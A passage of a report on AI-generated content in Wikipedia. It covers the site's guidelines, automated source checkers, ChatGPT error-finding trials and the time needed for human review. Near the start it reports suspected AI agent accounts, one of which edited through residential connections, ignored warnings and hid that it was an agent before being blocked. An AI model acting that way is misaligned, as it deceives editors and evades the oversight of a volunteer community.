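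Nobody seems to have published a check of that statement. A check would have been useful because the agent chose its own subjects instead of taking an evaluator's test. The account was blocked for how it operated, so the block doesn't show whether the sourcing was good.

Editors were already debating how to protect the site from agents. Some argued that the rules against bot-like editing covered them. Others replied that those rules were meant for very fast or high-volume editing, and an agent can easily edit at a human pace. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made model-written edits to many articles through residential internet connections, ignored warnings, and had not identified itself as an agent. Administrators blocked it too. Both accounts were fairly easy to catch, and an agent that hid itself better would not appear in this record.

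### The rules and the reasons for them

English Wikipedia tightened its rules on model-written text in three steps. The first, in August 2025, was a rule called G15, which lets an administrator immediately delete a page that shows clear signs of machine generation that no person has reviewed. An ordinary deletion discussion can last a week. Typical signs are nonexistent references and sentences in which the chatbot addresses its user. A high score from a detector is not sufficient grounds for deletion, as 林 explains.

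Volunteers supported the rule because bad drafts were taking up so much of their time. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, a news report from that year, quotes one reviewer who was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts" and another who complained that cleaning up invented references took up experienced editors' time. A volunteer may need hours to check a long article that a chatbot can produce in a minute.

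On 24 November 2025 the editors adopted a short guideline against using language models to create new articles from scratch, though it acknowledged that the models can be useful tools (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2025). It did not cover adding machine-written paragraphs to existing articles. According to Lebleu, who is also an administrator, it took so long to agree on more because editors thought change was necessary but found each proposal either too vague or too rigid, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026).

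Wikipedia's current guideline dates from 20 March 2026. Editors adopted it by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. It prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", because such text often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies. By the time the guideline was adopted, more and more of the reports to administrators concerned language models, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

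There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). They may also use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result. This exception would not have excused the errors in the Open Knowledge Association's work, since whoever publishes a translation remains responsible for it.

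The guideline is stricter than Wiki Education's procedure in one respect. It prohibits chatbot-written paragraphs even if every claim has a sound source, whereas Wiki Education lets a flagged paragraph return once its author has quoted the supporting passages. The two may have similar effects in practice, because nobody can prove who wrote a paragraph, and the English guideline includes a warning that some people write like language models.

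Other language editions make their own rules. German Wikipedia banned model-generated articles in February 2026, with almost two thirds of participants in favour. Its exceptions are wider, and heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* lists them as machine translation, help with finding errors, and research.

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He said that invented output had become less common with newer models but was still "very, very bad". Wales, who has tried using ChatGPT to review articles, saw a use for agents in alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

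### Editors who favour limited use

Many Wikipedia editors object only to unchecked text from language models, although the vote of March 2026 can suggest broader opposition. A proposed ban failed in 2023 partly because editors thought it too harsh, given the time that models could save. Even AI Cleanup said in 2024 that it did not want to prohibit responsible use (Harrison Dupre, 2024, *Wikipedia Declares War on AI Slop*). Most of the experienced editors whom Shao and colleagues consulted about STORM saw a use for it in their own editing.

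Wiki Education favours using chatbots before and after the writing. In its training, it suggests asking them to find gaps in an article, locate relevant sources and work out which database holds a paper. In autumn 2025 it asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey each time they used such a tool for their Wikipedia work. Of 102 responses, 87% called the tool helpful. Students also used chatbots to check finished drafts against the assignment's checklist and correct grammar. None reported using one to write the text, but they knew the course forbade it, so some may not have admitted it even in an anonymous survey.

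The survey measured whether students found the tools helpful, not whether the suggestions were right. Some respondents said they had discarded irrelevant ones. Such mistakes do little harm, because a student who follows up a useless source finds out by reading it. But a reader may never open a useless source that a chatbot has attached to a finished sentence.

Nearly all the evidence against model-written drafts concerns beginners, or contractors working fast. Wiki Education thinks it unlikely that long-standing, daily editors would paste in a chatbot's text without checking it against the sources. Such editors might use a research agent's draft well, by reading the sources it cites and rewriting from those. Wiki Education still advises everyone against this because, it says, checking such a draft takes longer than writing the article. It bases that claim on the month its staff spent on the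 178 flagged articles, which were probably much worse than a good agent's draft would be. Nobody has yet timed experienced editors both checking a draft and writing an article.

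## Software that checks claims against their sources

Wiki Education's staff needed a month to check 178 articles by hand. Much of that work is opening a cited page and looking for a fact, and software can now do a good part of it cheaply. An automatic checker compares a claim with its cited source and reports whether the source supports it. AI-text detectors such as Pangram estimate whether AI wrote the text, without opening the sources.

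The auditors at PwC and JPMorganChase used checkers to score agents. Finding individual faults requires a more accurate checker. An average score can be roughly right even if many of the separate verdicts are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

### How a checker works

Suppose an agent's article on the imaginary Ostrel Viaduct contains the sentences "The viaduct opened in 1887 and had eleven arches. It was then the longest bridge in the valley." The only citation, to the heritage register, follows the first sentence.

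A checker first splits the text into claims, here the opening date, the number of arches and the record length. It also replaces "it" with the viaduct's name, so that each claim makes sense on its own. Real sentences often contain more claims than this. A Wikimedia Foundation employee describes a test of automatic checks in *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia tracks technical work. In a sample of newly added claims, the first fifty averaged 4.5 components each. One claim was that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to join a major label, when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. A source could confirm the signing without giving the year or mentioning any other grunge band.

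The checker then has to find the citation that covers each claim. Simple programs assume that a citation covers only its own sentence, or all the text back to the previous citation. Neither rule finds a source for the viaduct's record length, because that sentence comes after the only citation. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of expert reports, uses a language model to recover such citations. The model sorts claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation, type B claims depend on one earlier in the same paragraph, and type C claims depend on one in a previous paragraph. The other three types cover structural and internal statements and claims with no recoverable source, which the checker skips.

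For a sentence s, the citations to check are

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

where C(s) is the set of citations attached to s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the earlier sentences on which its meaning depends. In the paper's example, a report cites a source for the high efficiency of a type of solar cell. The next sentence, which explains the cause of the improvement, has no citation and inherits that one. So does a claim in the following paragraph that solar farms will need less land. A claim that the panels can survive a hurricane inherits nothing, since no earlier sentence leads to it.

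A claim that inherits a citation from an earlier sentence passes only if the cited source supports it, so picking the wrong earlier sentence usually causes a false alarm rather than a false pass. Han and colleagues compared each stage with human annotations. With the small model GPT-5-mini, the software extracted about 91% of the claims the annotators had marked. It was weaker at deciding which claims to check, with an F1 score of 79 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the right items a program finds with the share of its picks that are right. Because the software misses some claims at these stages, they never reach the later ones.

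The software often fails to fetch the source. The Wikimedia test began with 300 edits from December 2025 that added a citation, and 251 of these yielded a claim and a web address. The software got a page from 192 of the addresses. Another 46 blocked the request or no longer existed, and 13 did not respond. Some of the 192 pages contained only an abstract or a paywall notice. The software could not check almost half of the citations, including those with no web address, such as citations to books.

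A checker can look up a reference in a scholarly database to see whether it exists. *CiteCheck* (2026) presents a program that finds the closest real publications, has a model compare the details, and labels the reference as exact or as having minor or major errors. It labelled 88.9% of physics references correctly in a test set that included altered and invented ones. GPT, Claude and Gemini models did worse, even with web search. The program does not check whether a real paper contains the claim it is cited for.

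Many sources are too long to give to a model cheaply in full, so software can rank the passages by relevance and pass on only the best. This can leave out the evidence. Han's group measured cost and F1 for several ways of checking claims with GPT-5-mini:

| Method | F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| One claim at a time, full source | 87.25 | $12.84 |
| 20 claims citing the same source together, full source | 91.61 | $3.46 |
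| 20 claims together, selected passages only | 87.25 | $0.95 |

Han and colleagues chose the cheapest method for their benchmark. The more accurate method would cost less than a dollar extra for an encyclopedia article with a few hundred claims.

Finally, the model gives a verdict, usually that the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. Some checkers also allow a verdict of partial support. A good checker also quotes the evidence. Phlsph7, in *Source Verification AI Assistant*, describes an early Wikipedia script that only quotes evidence. The user selects a sentence and pastes in the source, and the script quotes the passages that seem to support the sentence. According to its page, the script may miss supporting passages or quote irrelevant ones.

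When a checker quotes the passage that supports a claim, its verdict is quick to confirm. An ordinary program can test whether the quoted words occur in the source, and an editor can read them in seconds. A verdict of "not supported" can take longer to confirm because no quotation can show that a fact is absent, so an editor may have to read the whole source.

### A checker for Wikipedia editors

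Any Wikipedia editor can install a script called AI Source Verification, which the volunteer Alaexis developed from an older script by another editor, Polygnotus. The user opens a sidebar, clicks a citation and presses a button. The script takes the text between that citation and the previous one, downloads the cited page and sends both to a language model. Users can choose Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or a free open-source model. The model returns "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported" with an explanation. If a source is offline or behind a paywall, the user can paste in its text. In early 2026 the script cut sources off at 12,000 characters, so it would have missed a fact near the end of a long report.

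Alaexis reports in *AI Source Verification* that the tool catches about 70% of citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of sound ones. Most of its flags on Wikipedia are still false alarms, because only about one in 20 to 50 citations checked has a real problem.

How useful such a tool is therefore depends on how bad the text is. The table applies Alaexis's rates to 1,000 citations, assuming the full 15% false-alarm rate.

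| Unsupported citations per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Share of passed citations that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 143 | 20% | 2% |
| 300 | 210 | 90 | 105 | 67% | 13% |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 75 | 82% | 26% |

The top row fits Alaexis's experience of 35 real problems in 1,000 citations, or about one in 29. The middle row is closer to the published version of Walden and colleagues' study, which put the share of unsupported claims in Wikipedia biographies at about 30%. The bottom row resembles many of the agents in PwC's audit. On a text that bad, most flags are right, but about a quarter of the citations that pass are still unsupported. An editor could use the flags to decide where to start but could not rely on the passes.

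These rates are rough. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, Alaexis mentions a collection of about 100 checks. If the tests used a set of that size, the 70% may rest on only a few bad citations. Agents also tend to cite pages that are on the right subject but lack the specific fact, and these are probably harder to catch than pages about something else. On the Phabricator page, Alaexis describes the open-source models as only slightly worse than Claude, but on the script's own page, Alaexis describes them as far behind the commercial models.

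In the Wikimedia test, the author ran a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on 37 of the sample's claims and found five false alarms, where the model marked down a claim that the source supported. In two cases the software had dropped the publication date when it extracted the text, which should be easy to fix. In two others the model marked the claim down because the source didn't confirm a minor detail, such as the singer Sabrina Carpenter being American. The fifth was borderline, because the article said "many" where the source gave a few examples. Alaexis also points out that existing tools cannot handle several citations that each support part of one claim.

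Only 14 people were actively using the script in spring 2026. Running such checks automatically would cover far more text. Editors using Wikipedia's visual editor added citations in 78,460 edits in December 2025, and if software could read half of the sources, it would assess almost one edit a minute. Foundation staff were discussing whether to show the results to newcomers as they write or only to experienced editors who patrol new edits. Alaexis worried that false alarms would discourage new editors. Newcomers' citations do need attention. Among the first 51 claims the test's author read by hand, all from people with fewer than ten edits, the source fully supported about 30%, partly supported 25% and did not support another 25%. The rest had foreign-language or unreadable sources.

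### Asking a chatbot to find errors

A chatbot with web search can compare an entire article with whatever it finds, including pages the article doesn't cite. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, published in the *Signpost* in December 2025, Tilman Bayer tested this on Featured Articles. Each day for a month from 5 October, Bayer gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5 with extended thinking, the article featured on Wikipedia's main page and asked it to "find at least one error". Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits to Wikipedia, checked every reported error by hand.

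ChatGPT reported 56 errors in 31 articles. Bayer accepted 38 of the reports (68%), rejected 13 and could not decide on four. The remaining report was factually correct but concerned a date for which the article had followed Wikipedia's conventions. At least one report was valid in 28 of the 31 articles.

One of the genuine errors was in the entry on a New York skyscraper. A probable vandal had changed the number of floors, and the wrong figure had stood for five years. Another entry said a snooker player needed "four snookers" in a frame, apparently because a copy editor had misread "foul shots". In a separate trial on German Wikipedia, ChatGPT found two figures that had been wrong by a factor of 1,000 for more than 11 years, in an article that had passed the equivalent review.

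In one false alarm, ChatGPT objected to a sound citation in Wikipedia's article on the video game *Terraria*. The article gives the game's sales as 64 million copies, and ChatGPT said the cited page was about a different game, *The Witcher 3*. The page was mainly about that game, but it also mentioned *Terraria*'s 64 million. ChatGPT seems to have judged the page by its main subject.

The other concerned the Siege of Tunis, during a revolt against Carthage. The article dates the siege of the last rebel towns to March 237 BC, and ChatGPT objected that the ancient historian Polybius gives no month. The date came from a 2007 book by the historian Hoyos, which supports it. Bayer suspects that ChatGPT could not read the book and relied too heavily on Polybius, whose work is free online. The article did omit that the book presents the date as approximate, but ChatGPT could have found this omission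 only by reading the book.

Bayer traces four more of the 13 false alarms to ChatGPT misreading the page's formatting, and suspects the same cause for a fifth. For example, ChatGPT reported that words were missing from the article on the African striped weasel, although they appeared normally to readers.

The experiment does not estimate how many errors ChatGPT missed, because nobody compiled a separate list of the errors in those articles. The prompt also asks for at least one error, which encourages a model to report one even when the article is sound. With only 31 articles, the uncertainty range around the 90% figure is about 75% to 97%.

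Several editors commenting beneath the article also called its headline misleading. One pointed out that main-page articles are not typical of Featured Articles, since Wikipedia picks them for variety and many passed review recently. Another defended the original wording of a sentence about the British fourpence coin, arguing that Bayer's change expressed a doubt that was not in the source. In the same case, the source ChatGPT gave for its proposed wording did not support it. An editor who works mainly from printed books thought the method could find inconsistencies within an article but did not trust it for anything else, and expected careless users to add ChatGPT's mistakes to articles.

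404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reports that Wales used ChatGPT to review a draft article in July 2025, before GPT-5's release, and suggested that a model could help in the process of creating articles. Editors replied that its feedback was full of mistakes. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025), it misidentified Wikipedia's policies and recommended press releases as sources, which the policies do not allow. Editors argued that a system giving wrong advice would undermine Wikipedia's reliance on human judgment.

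Bayer's trial went better partly because an experienced editor checked the model's warnings before changing the article and could reject the false alarms. Someone writing a first draft usually doesn't know the policies well enough to recognise bad advice about them.

### Contradictions between Wikipedia articles

A checker can also look for contradictions within Wikipedia without opening any of the cited sources. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents a program called CLAIRE that takes one fact at a time and searches the rest of Wikipedia for statements that conflict with it.

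An ordinary fact-checking program can stop when it finds support for a claim, but CLAIRE has to keep looking for passages that contradict it. For example, a table in Wikipedia's article on the Duke of Châtellerault, a French title, dated the title's creation to 1492. Other Wikipedia passages show that the first duke was born in 1492 and received the title in 1515. The model bases each new search on what it has already found. It can also look up the difference between people with similar names or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent.

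Semnani's group tested CLAIRE with eight experienced Wikipedia editors, who had a median of 2,124 edits. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, which ran as a browser extension and highlighted suspicious claims. They spent another 30 minutes on a different article without it, using any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident using it.

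Eight people are a small sample, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. On an ordinary article, an editor would spend more time dismissing false alarms. When the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 random Wikipedia facts, it flagged 44, and they confirmed 23 of these by hand. They conclude that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact on Wikipedia, with an error range of 1.6% to 5.0%.

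CLAIRE was less reliable on a harder test set. Given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact picked at random, it would score the contradictory one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2025) quotes the lead author's view that models are not ready to do this work alone but are effective "copilots". It also notes that the browser extension did not seem to be publicly available.

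Comparing a research agent's draft with existing articles could help editors check it even when it cites books or paywalled pages. If the draft's date for an event disagrees with three existing articles, an editor knows to look at that date. The disagreement doesn't show which date is wrong, so the editor must still check the sources. The software would also miss an invented fact that no other article mentions.

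### Whether a writing agent can check itself

Agents would deliver fewer faulty drafts if they checked their own claims first, but asking a model to review its work has had poor results. In one earlier experiment, a round of self-criticism left most reports from Perplexity's agent without citations. In the study by Singha Roy and colleagues, revision barely helped until the models received the cited documents.

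Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, used artificial puzzles to isolate the effect of new evidence. Each puzzle gave the model a table of five candidates and a rule, and the model had to name the one candidate that qualified or answer that the table did not establish one. One value that could change the answer was missing from the table. The model was told that a missing value was unknown, not false, and could make one lookup to find it. The open model Qwen3-32B usually made the lookup, but in 33 of 512 responses it named a candidate without looking up the value.

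Bronder then restarted each of those 33 conversations from the point where the model had answered and supplied one of three replies to the lookup the model had skipped. The replies differed by a single character.

| Reply to the skipped lookup | What the model did |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out its answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| A value that supported its answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
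| No value | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

The model therefore withdrew its unfounded answer every time it saw disqualifying evidence, and never when it only got another turn. Bronder did not test whether new evidence could lead a model from "not established" to the right candidate.

A separate experiment with 64 puzzles used an outside program to determine when to check. The program tried every possible value of the missing entry. If the correct answer depended on that value, it treated any firm answer from the model as unsupported and fetched the evidence. It found 21 unsupported answers, of which ten were wrong and 11 were right by luck. With the evidence, the model corrected all ten and kept the other 11. The program didn't need to know the right answers because it tested only whether the model's answers were supported.

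These puzzles are much simpler than writing an encyclopedia article, because the table marked the gap and one lookup was certain to fill it, whereas nobody marks the gaps in an agent's notes. Another model, Gemma 4, made the lookup in all 512 of its responses, so the problem doesn't affect every system.

The results still suggest that developers should not let the writing model decide when to check its claims. Ordinary software can reopen the cited page for every claim and give the model the relevant passage. When an article's citation fails, the page often does not mention the claim at all, which is more like getting no value than getting one that rules the answer out. A model that finds nothing on the page might keep its claim, as Qwen did in the third row of the table. The software should therefore require the model to quote the supporting passage, and delete the claim or send the agent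 back to search if the model can't.

### What checkers miss

In the Wikimedia test, the checker couldn't assess almost half of the citations because it couldn't read their sources. A checker should report such citations separately. Counting them as unsupported would give editors false alarms about some of the best sources, such as scholarly books, and leaving them out could let an agent get a clean result by citing books it never opened.

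A chatbot that cannot open a book may also rely on a worse source. According to ChatGPT's reply to Bayer, John Bullock Clark, a Confederate politician, served only in the second session of his last Congress. An editor quoted a printed history in which he attended the first. Bayer thinks ChatGPT may have misread a symbol in another Wikipedia article's list of members.

Errors that the writer and the checker share are harder to detect. Wikipedia's article on the actor Chris Pratt stated that *People* magazine had ranked him second among the sexiest men of 2014. It cited a HuffPost article that clearly supports this, but *People* does not seem to have published such a ranking. A checker that only compared the sentence with its source would have passed it. ChatGPT questioned the claim because it had also searched the magazine's own coverage. Searching more widely is also risky because many web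 pages repeat text from Wikipedia, including its mistakes.

If a different model checks the article, it may have information that the writing model lacks, but this would not help if both relied on the same faulty page.

Checks of whether a source supports a claim also don't assess the quality of the source. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores cited web pages on eight qualities, including accuracy, objectivity, freshness and whether anyone takes responsibility for the content.

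Retracted studies are seriously flawed sources. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model, to assess 217 studies 30 times each. All the studies had been retracted or had other known problems, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Newer models that can search may do better, but ordinary software can check for retractions without a model by looking up papers in a database.

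Software can also suggest better sources. Scientific American describes a system called SIDE, which flagged weak citations on Wikipedia and looked for replacements online. When Wikipedia users compared the results, 21% preferred SIDE's citation, 10% preferred the existing one and 39% had no preference.

A checker starts from the claims in the text, so omissions are the hardest fault for it to find. Wiki Live Challenge finds them by comparing an agent's article with a Good Article, but most subjects do not have one. For each of their 50 report topics, Han's group instead had an expert write a list of what the report should contain and another expert review it. Model judges and human experts then scored the same 45 reports. The models ranked pairs of reports in the same order as the experts 76% of the time with only general criteria, and 84% of the time when they also had the list for the topic.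 This method requires an expert to write a new list for every article.

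## What is left for the human reviewer

Before publishing a research agent's article, an editor has to read it and check at least some of its sources. Software can shorten this work but cannot do all of it. The remaining time depends mainly on how many claims the article makes and how carefully people check them.

### The reviewer's tasks

The table lists the tasks in the order a reviewer would do them. All but the last apply to each claim separately.

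| Task | What software can do | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the source exists | Look the reference up in a database | Trace works that no database lists |
| Obtain it | Download open pages, find archived copies | Log in to libraries, order printed books |
| Find the passage | Search the text and quote the likeliest lines | Read the whole source if the search finds nothing |
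| Compare it with the claim | Give a verdict with a quotation | Settle borderline cases and verdicts of "not supported" |
| Judge the source | Look for retractions and sites with a bad record | Decide whether the source is good enough for this claim |
| Judge weight, omissions and original research | Compare the text with related articles | Nearly all of it |

Software saves reviewers the most time by finding the relevant passage in a source. If the inquiry report on the imaginary Ostrel Viaduct's collapse were 300 pages long, a program could find every mention of the contractor in seconds.

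Checking whether a passage supports a claim is harder to automate, partly because people disagree about what counts as support. Han and colleagues had two people with master's-level knowledge of the subjects judge the same 100 claims. Their agreement score was 0.80, well above the 0.54 for claims in Wikipedia biographies. They followed a strict rule that the source had to contain the claim's core facts clearly and directly. Reviewers who share an article would probably save time by agreeing on such a rule first.

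The work in the last row depends on the size of the literature more than on the number of claims.

### Errors and hours in an article of 150 claims

If every claim has the same chance *p* of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the chance that an article of 150 claims has no unsupported claims is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 22%. At 5%, it is about 0.05%, or one article in 2,000. For an article to have a 50% chance of having none, the error rate would have to be about 0.46%, or one claim in 220.

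Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads one source may use it for several claims. If bad claims always came in groups of three, then at a 1% error rate about 60% of articles would have none, and the rest would have at least three each.

How long a full check takes depends heavily on the material. In an experiment reported in *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 students checked model-written biographies, accounts of events and science explanations, most often against a Wikipedia page one click away. Each check took 3.52 minutes on average, a rate at which 150 claims would take 8.8 hours. With a tool that pointed out doubtful details and suggested how to check them, the average fell to 2.65 minutes, or 6.6 hours for 150 claims.

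Checking is much faster when several claims come from one short text. In a larger experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people took 45.8 seconds per judgement when checking five answers against an open popular-science article. At that rate, 150 claims would take under two hours.

Technical reports are at the other extreme. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 400 hours checking 944 claims from research agents' reports against the wider literature as well as the cited pages. About a third of that time went to repeat rounds, so a first check took roughly 17 minutes per claim. At that rate, one expert would need about 42 hours to check a 150-claim article of this kind.

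A reasonable estimate of the reviewer's time is about nine hours for an article on a general subject with sources online. This excludes time to obtain books or to judge the article as a whole.

### How well people check

Irons's group recruited 162 people online and asked them to judge 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were plausible errors that the researchers had told a model to write. One third of the participants could read the full article. Another third saw only the three paragraphs that search software ranked as most relevant, and the rest saw only a second model's explanation of the answer.

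| What participants saw | Seconds per judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it, since 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants with the explanation were the fastest and had almost the same overall accuracy as the others, but they missed more than half of the errors. Participants with only the paragraphs caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. All three groups were equally confident.

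The experiment's design made explanations look worse than they need to be. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, and participants who saw its explanation could not open the article. An automatic checker that looks for faults and quotes the source would probably mislead people less. The experiment is still a good reason for reviewers to read the passage before the checker's comments.

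Citations can also lead readers to trust a text more than they should. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust in the answers, even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

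Researchers with professional reasons to be careful also skip checks. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) had 16 academics spend half an hour on a research task of their own choice, using a chatbot and thinking aloud. The academics did not know the study was about checking. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, and the paper warns that this moment may never come. One participant confirmed that a quotation was accurate and then accepted the next two without checking them.

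Participants often checked an answer when it conflicted with something they already knew. People new to a topic often did not check at all. Some of those who did check searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had rephrased the point. Titles also misled them, and they had to open a paper to learn that it was about something else. The study probably understates how often people skip checks, since participants would not have said so aloud every time they decided to move on.

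Participants in *PaperTrail* (2026) had about 20 minutes per task, and more than half gave lack of time as a reason for not checking more, although the software showed them the evidence for each claim. Journal reviewers may be no more thorough. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

Expertise helps less than one might expect. *DeepFact* tested doctoral students who had published on the subject, using reports that answered the students' own questions. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, most of which the researchers had altered to introduce an error, such as a misattributed citation or a missing qualification. The students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, since 120 of the 143 were false. The students must have missed at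 least 33 of the false claims.

Experts did much better when they reviewed a checking agent's verdicts. After recording their own judgement, they read the agent's verdict and reasons and could change their minds. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round and 90.9% after the third, as the researchers brought in stronger agents. In the first round, the agent corrected the expert on 22.4% of the test claims and misled them on only 2.8%. On another 13.3%, the agent was wrong and the expert kept the right answer.

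This result is much more encouraging than that of the experiment with model explanations. The difference may be because the experts knew the subject, because they gave their own verdict before seeing the agent's, or because the researchers had warned them that the agent could be wrong. Rereading alone did not help. On the 16 test claims that both the expert and the agent got wrong, no expert found the right answer on rereading, though the agent's verdict may have reassured them.

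A reviewer who thinks a draft is better than it is finishes sooner and misses more errors, according to a mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026). Lijo tested this with a language model as the reviewer. When the prompt understated the writer's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. Nobody has run the same test on people, but an editor who hears that an agent is "99% accurate" may well react the same way.

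### Triage and sampling

A reviewer can save time by reading only the claims that an automatic checker flags, a method known as triage. Suppose that 15 of an article's 150 claims are bad, and the checker flags 90% of the bad claims and 10% of the sound ones. On average, the reviewer then reads 27 claims, half of them sound, and 1.5 bad ones go unread. Only about one such article in five ends up with no bad claims.

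That assumes the reviewer judges every flagged claim correctly, but the experiments suggest that people catch about 70% of the bad claims they examine. Participants with the full article caught about 74%. Users of Mei's tool judged claims correctly 72.5% of the time, and nearly all the claims they checked contained errors. The table compares ways of reviewing the same article, at 3.52 minutes per claim. The row for the weaker checker uses the rates Alaexis reported for the Wikipedia script.

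| Review | Claims read | Hours | Bad claims left by a perfect reviewer | Bad claims left by a reviewer who catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Random sample of 60 | 60 | 3.5 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Triage: 70% caught, 15% false alarms | 31 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Triage: 90% caught, 10% false alarms | 27 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Every claim | 150 | 8.8 | 0 | 4.5 |

A realistic reviewer who checks every claim takes more than five times as long as one who uses the better checker for triage, and removes only one more bad claim. The reviewer could spend the time saved by triage reading the flagged claims more carefully or looking for omissions.

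The savings are smaller in practice because flagged claims take longer than average to settle, and the reviewer also has to check every claim whose source the software cannot open. If the software could not open the sources for half the claims, as in the Wikimedia test, the reviewer would read about 89 claims in 5.2 hours and save only 40% of the reviewing time.

Triage can also make people less careful with the rest of the text. Six of Mei's 18 participants worried that following the tool's suggestions would fragment their reading or narrow their attention, and one admitted that they did not read the unmarked parts very carefully.

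A reviewer can also check a random sample of claims to decide whether an agent's work is good enough to accept. If 60 random claims contain no errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%, because at a 5% error rate a sample of 60 would be free of errors only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A single error in the sample raises the upper limit to nearly 8%.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* claims checked without finding an error, so proving a lower rate takes many more checks. For 1%, it takes 299 claims and about 17.5 hours. An editor who receives many articles from the same agent could spread these checks across them, drawing a few claims from each so that one bad article doesn't distort the result. The editor would need a new sample whenever the developer changed the agent.

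Checking only a sample of claims is a poor way to remove errors from a single article, as the table shows. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every reference that a model generates itself, but only a 25% sample when a tool extracts facts from indexed papers. In an article with 150 claims, a 25% sample is 38 claims, and finding no errors in those would not rule out nine bad claims among the rest.

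A small sample is more useful for testing the checker. If a fifth of the claims the checker passed were unsupported, a random sample of 30 passed claims would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if only one or two unsupported claims had got through, the sample would usually miss them.

### Whether checking takes longer than writing

After its month of checking, Wiki Education concluded that its staff could have written the articles in less time. Whether this holds for another draft depends on how many claims are bad and how long each takes to check. If checking a claim takes *c* minutes, researching and writing one takes *h* minutes, and the reviewer has to redo a share *p* of the claims, then checking is quicker when

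*c* + *p* × *h* < *h*, or *p* < 1 − *c*/*h*

If checking a claim takes 3.52 minutes (Mei's figure for *c*) and writing one takes an assumed 10 minutes (*h*), checking is quicker than writing from scratch as long as fewer than about 65% of the claims are bad. If writing takes 5 minutes per claim, the limit drops to 30%. In PwC's audit, between 23% and 61% of the commercial models' claims lacked support, so an editor could reasonably judge either approach quicker for those agents. Wiki Education's staff were right about the articles they had, since nearly every cited sentence in most of them failed verification.

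The formula leaves out the time it takes to judge the whole article. A writer learns the literature while researching, but a reviewer who doesn't know the subject must read it separately to judge whether the article gives each point due weight and what it omits. That could take nearly as long as writing the article, so checking is most likely to be worthwhile for an editor who already knows the subject. An editor can often just delete a bad claim, which takes almost no time but makes the article less complete. A human-written article would need checking too, given how often Wikipedia's own citations fail.

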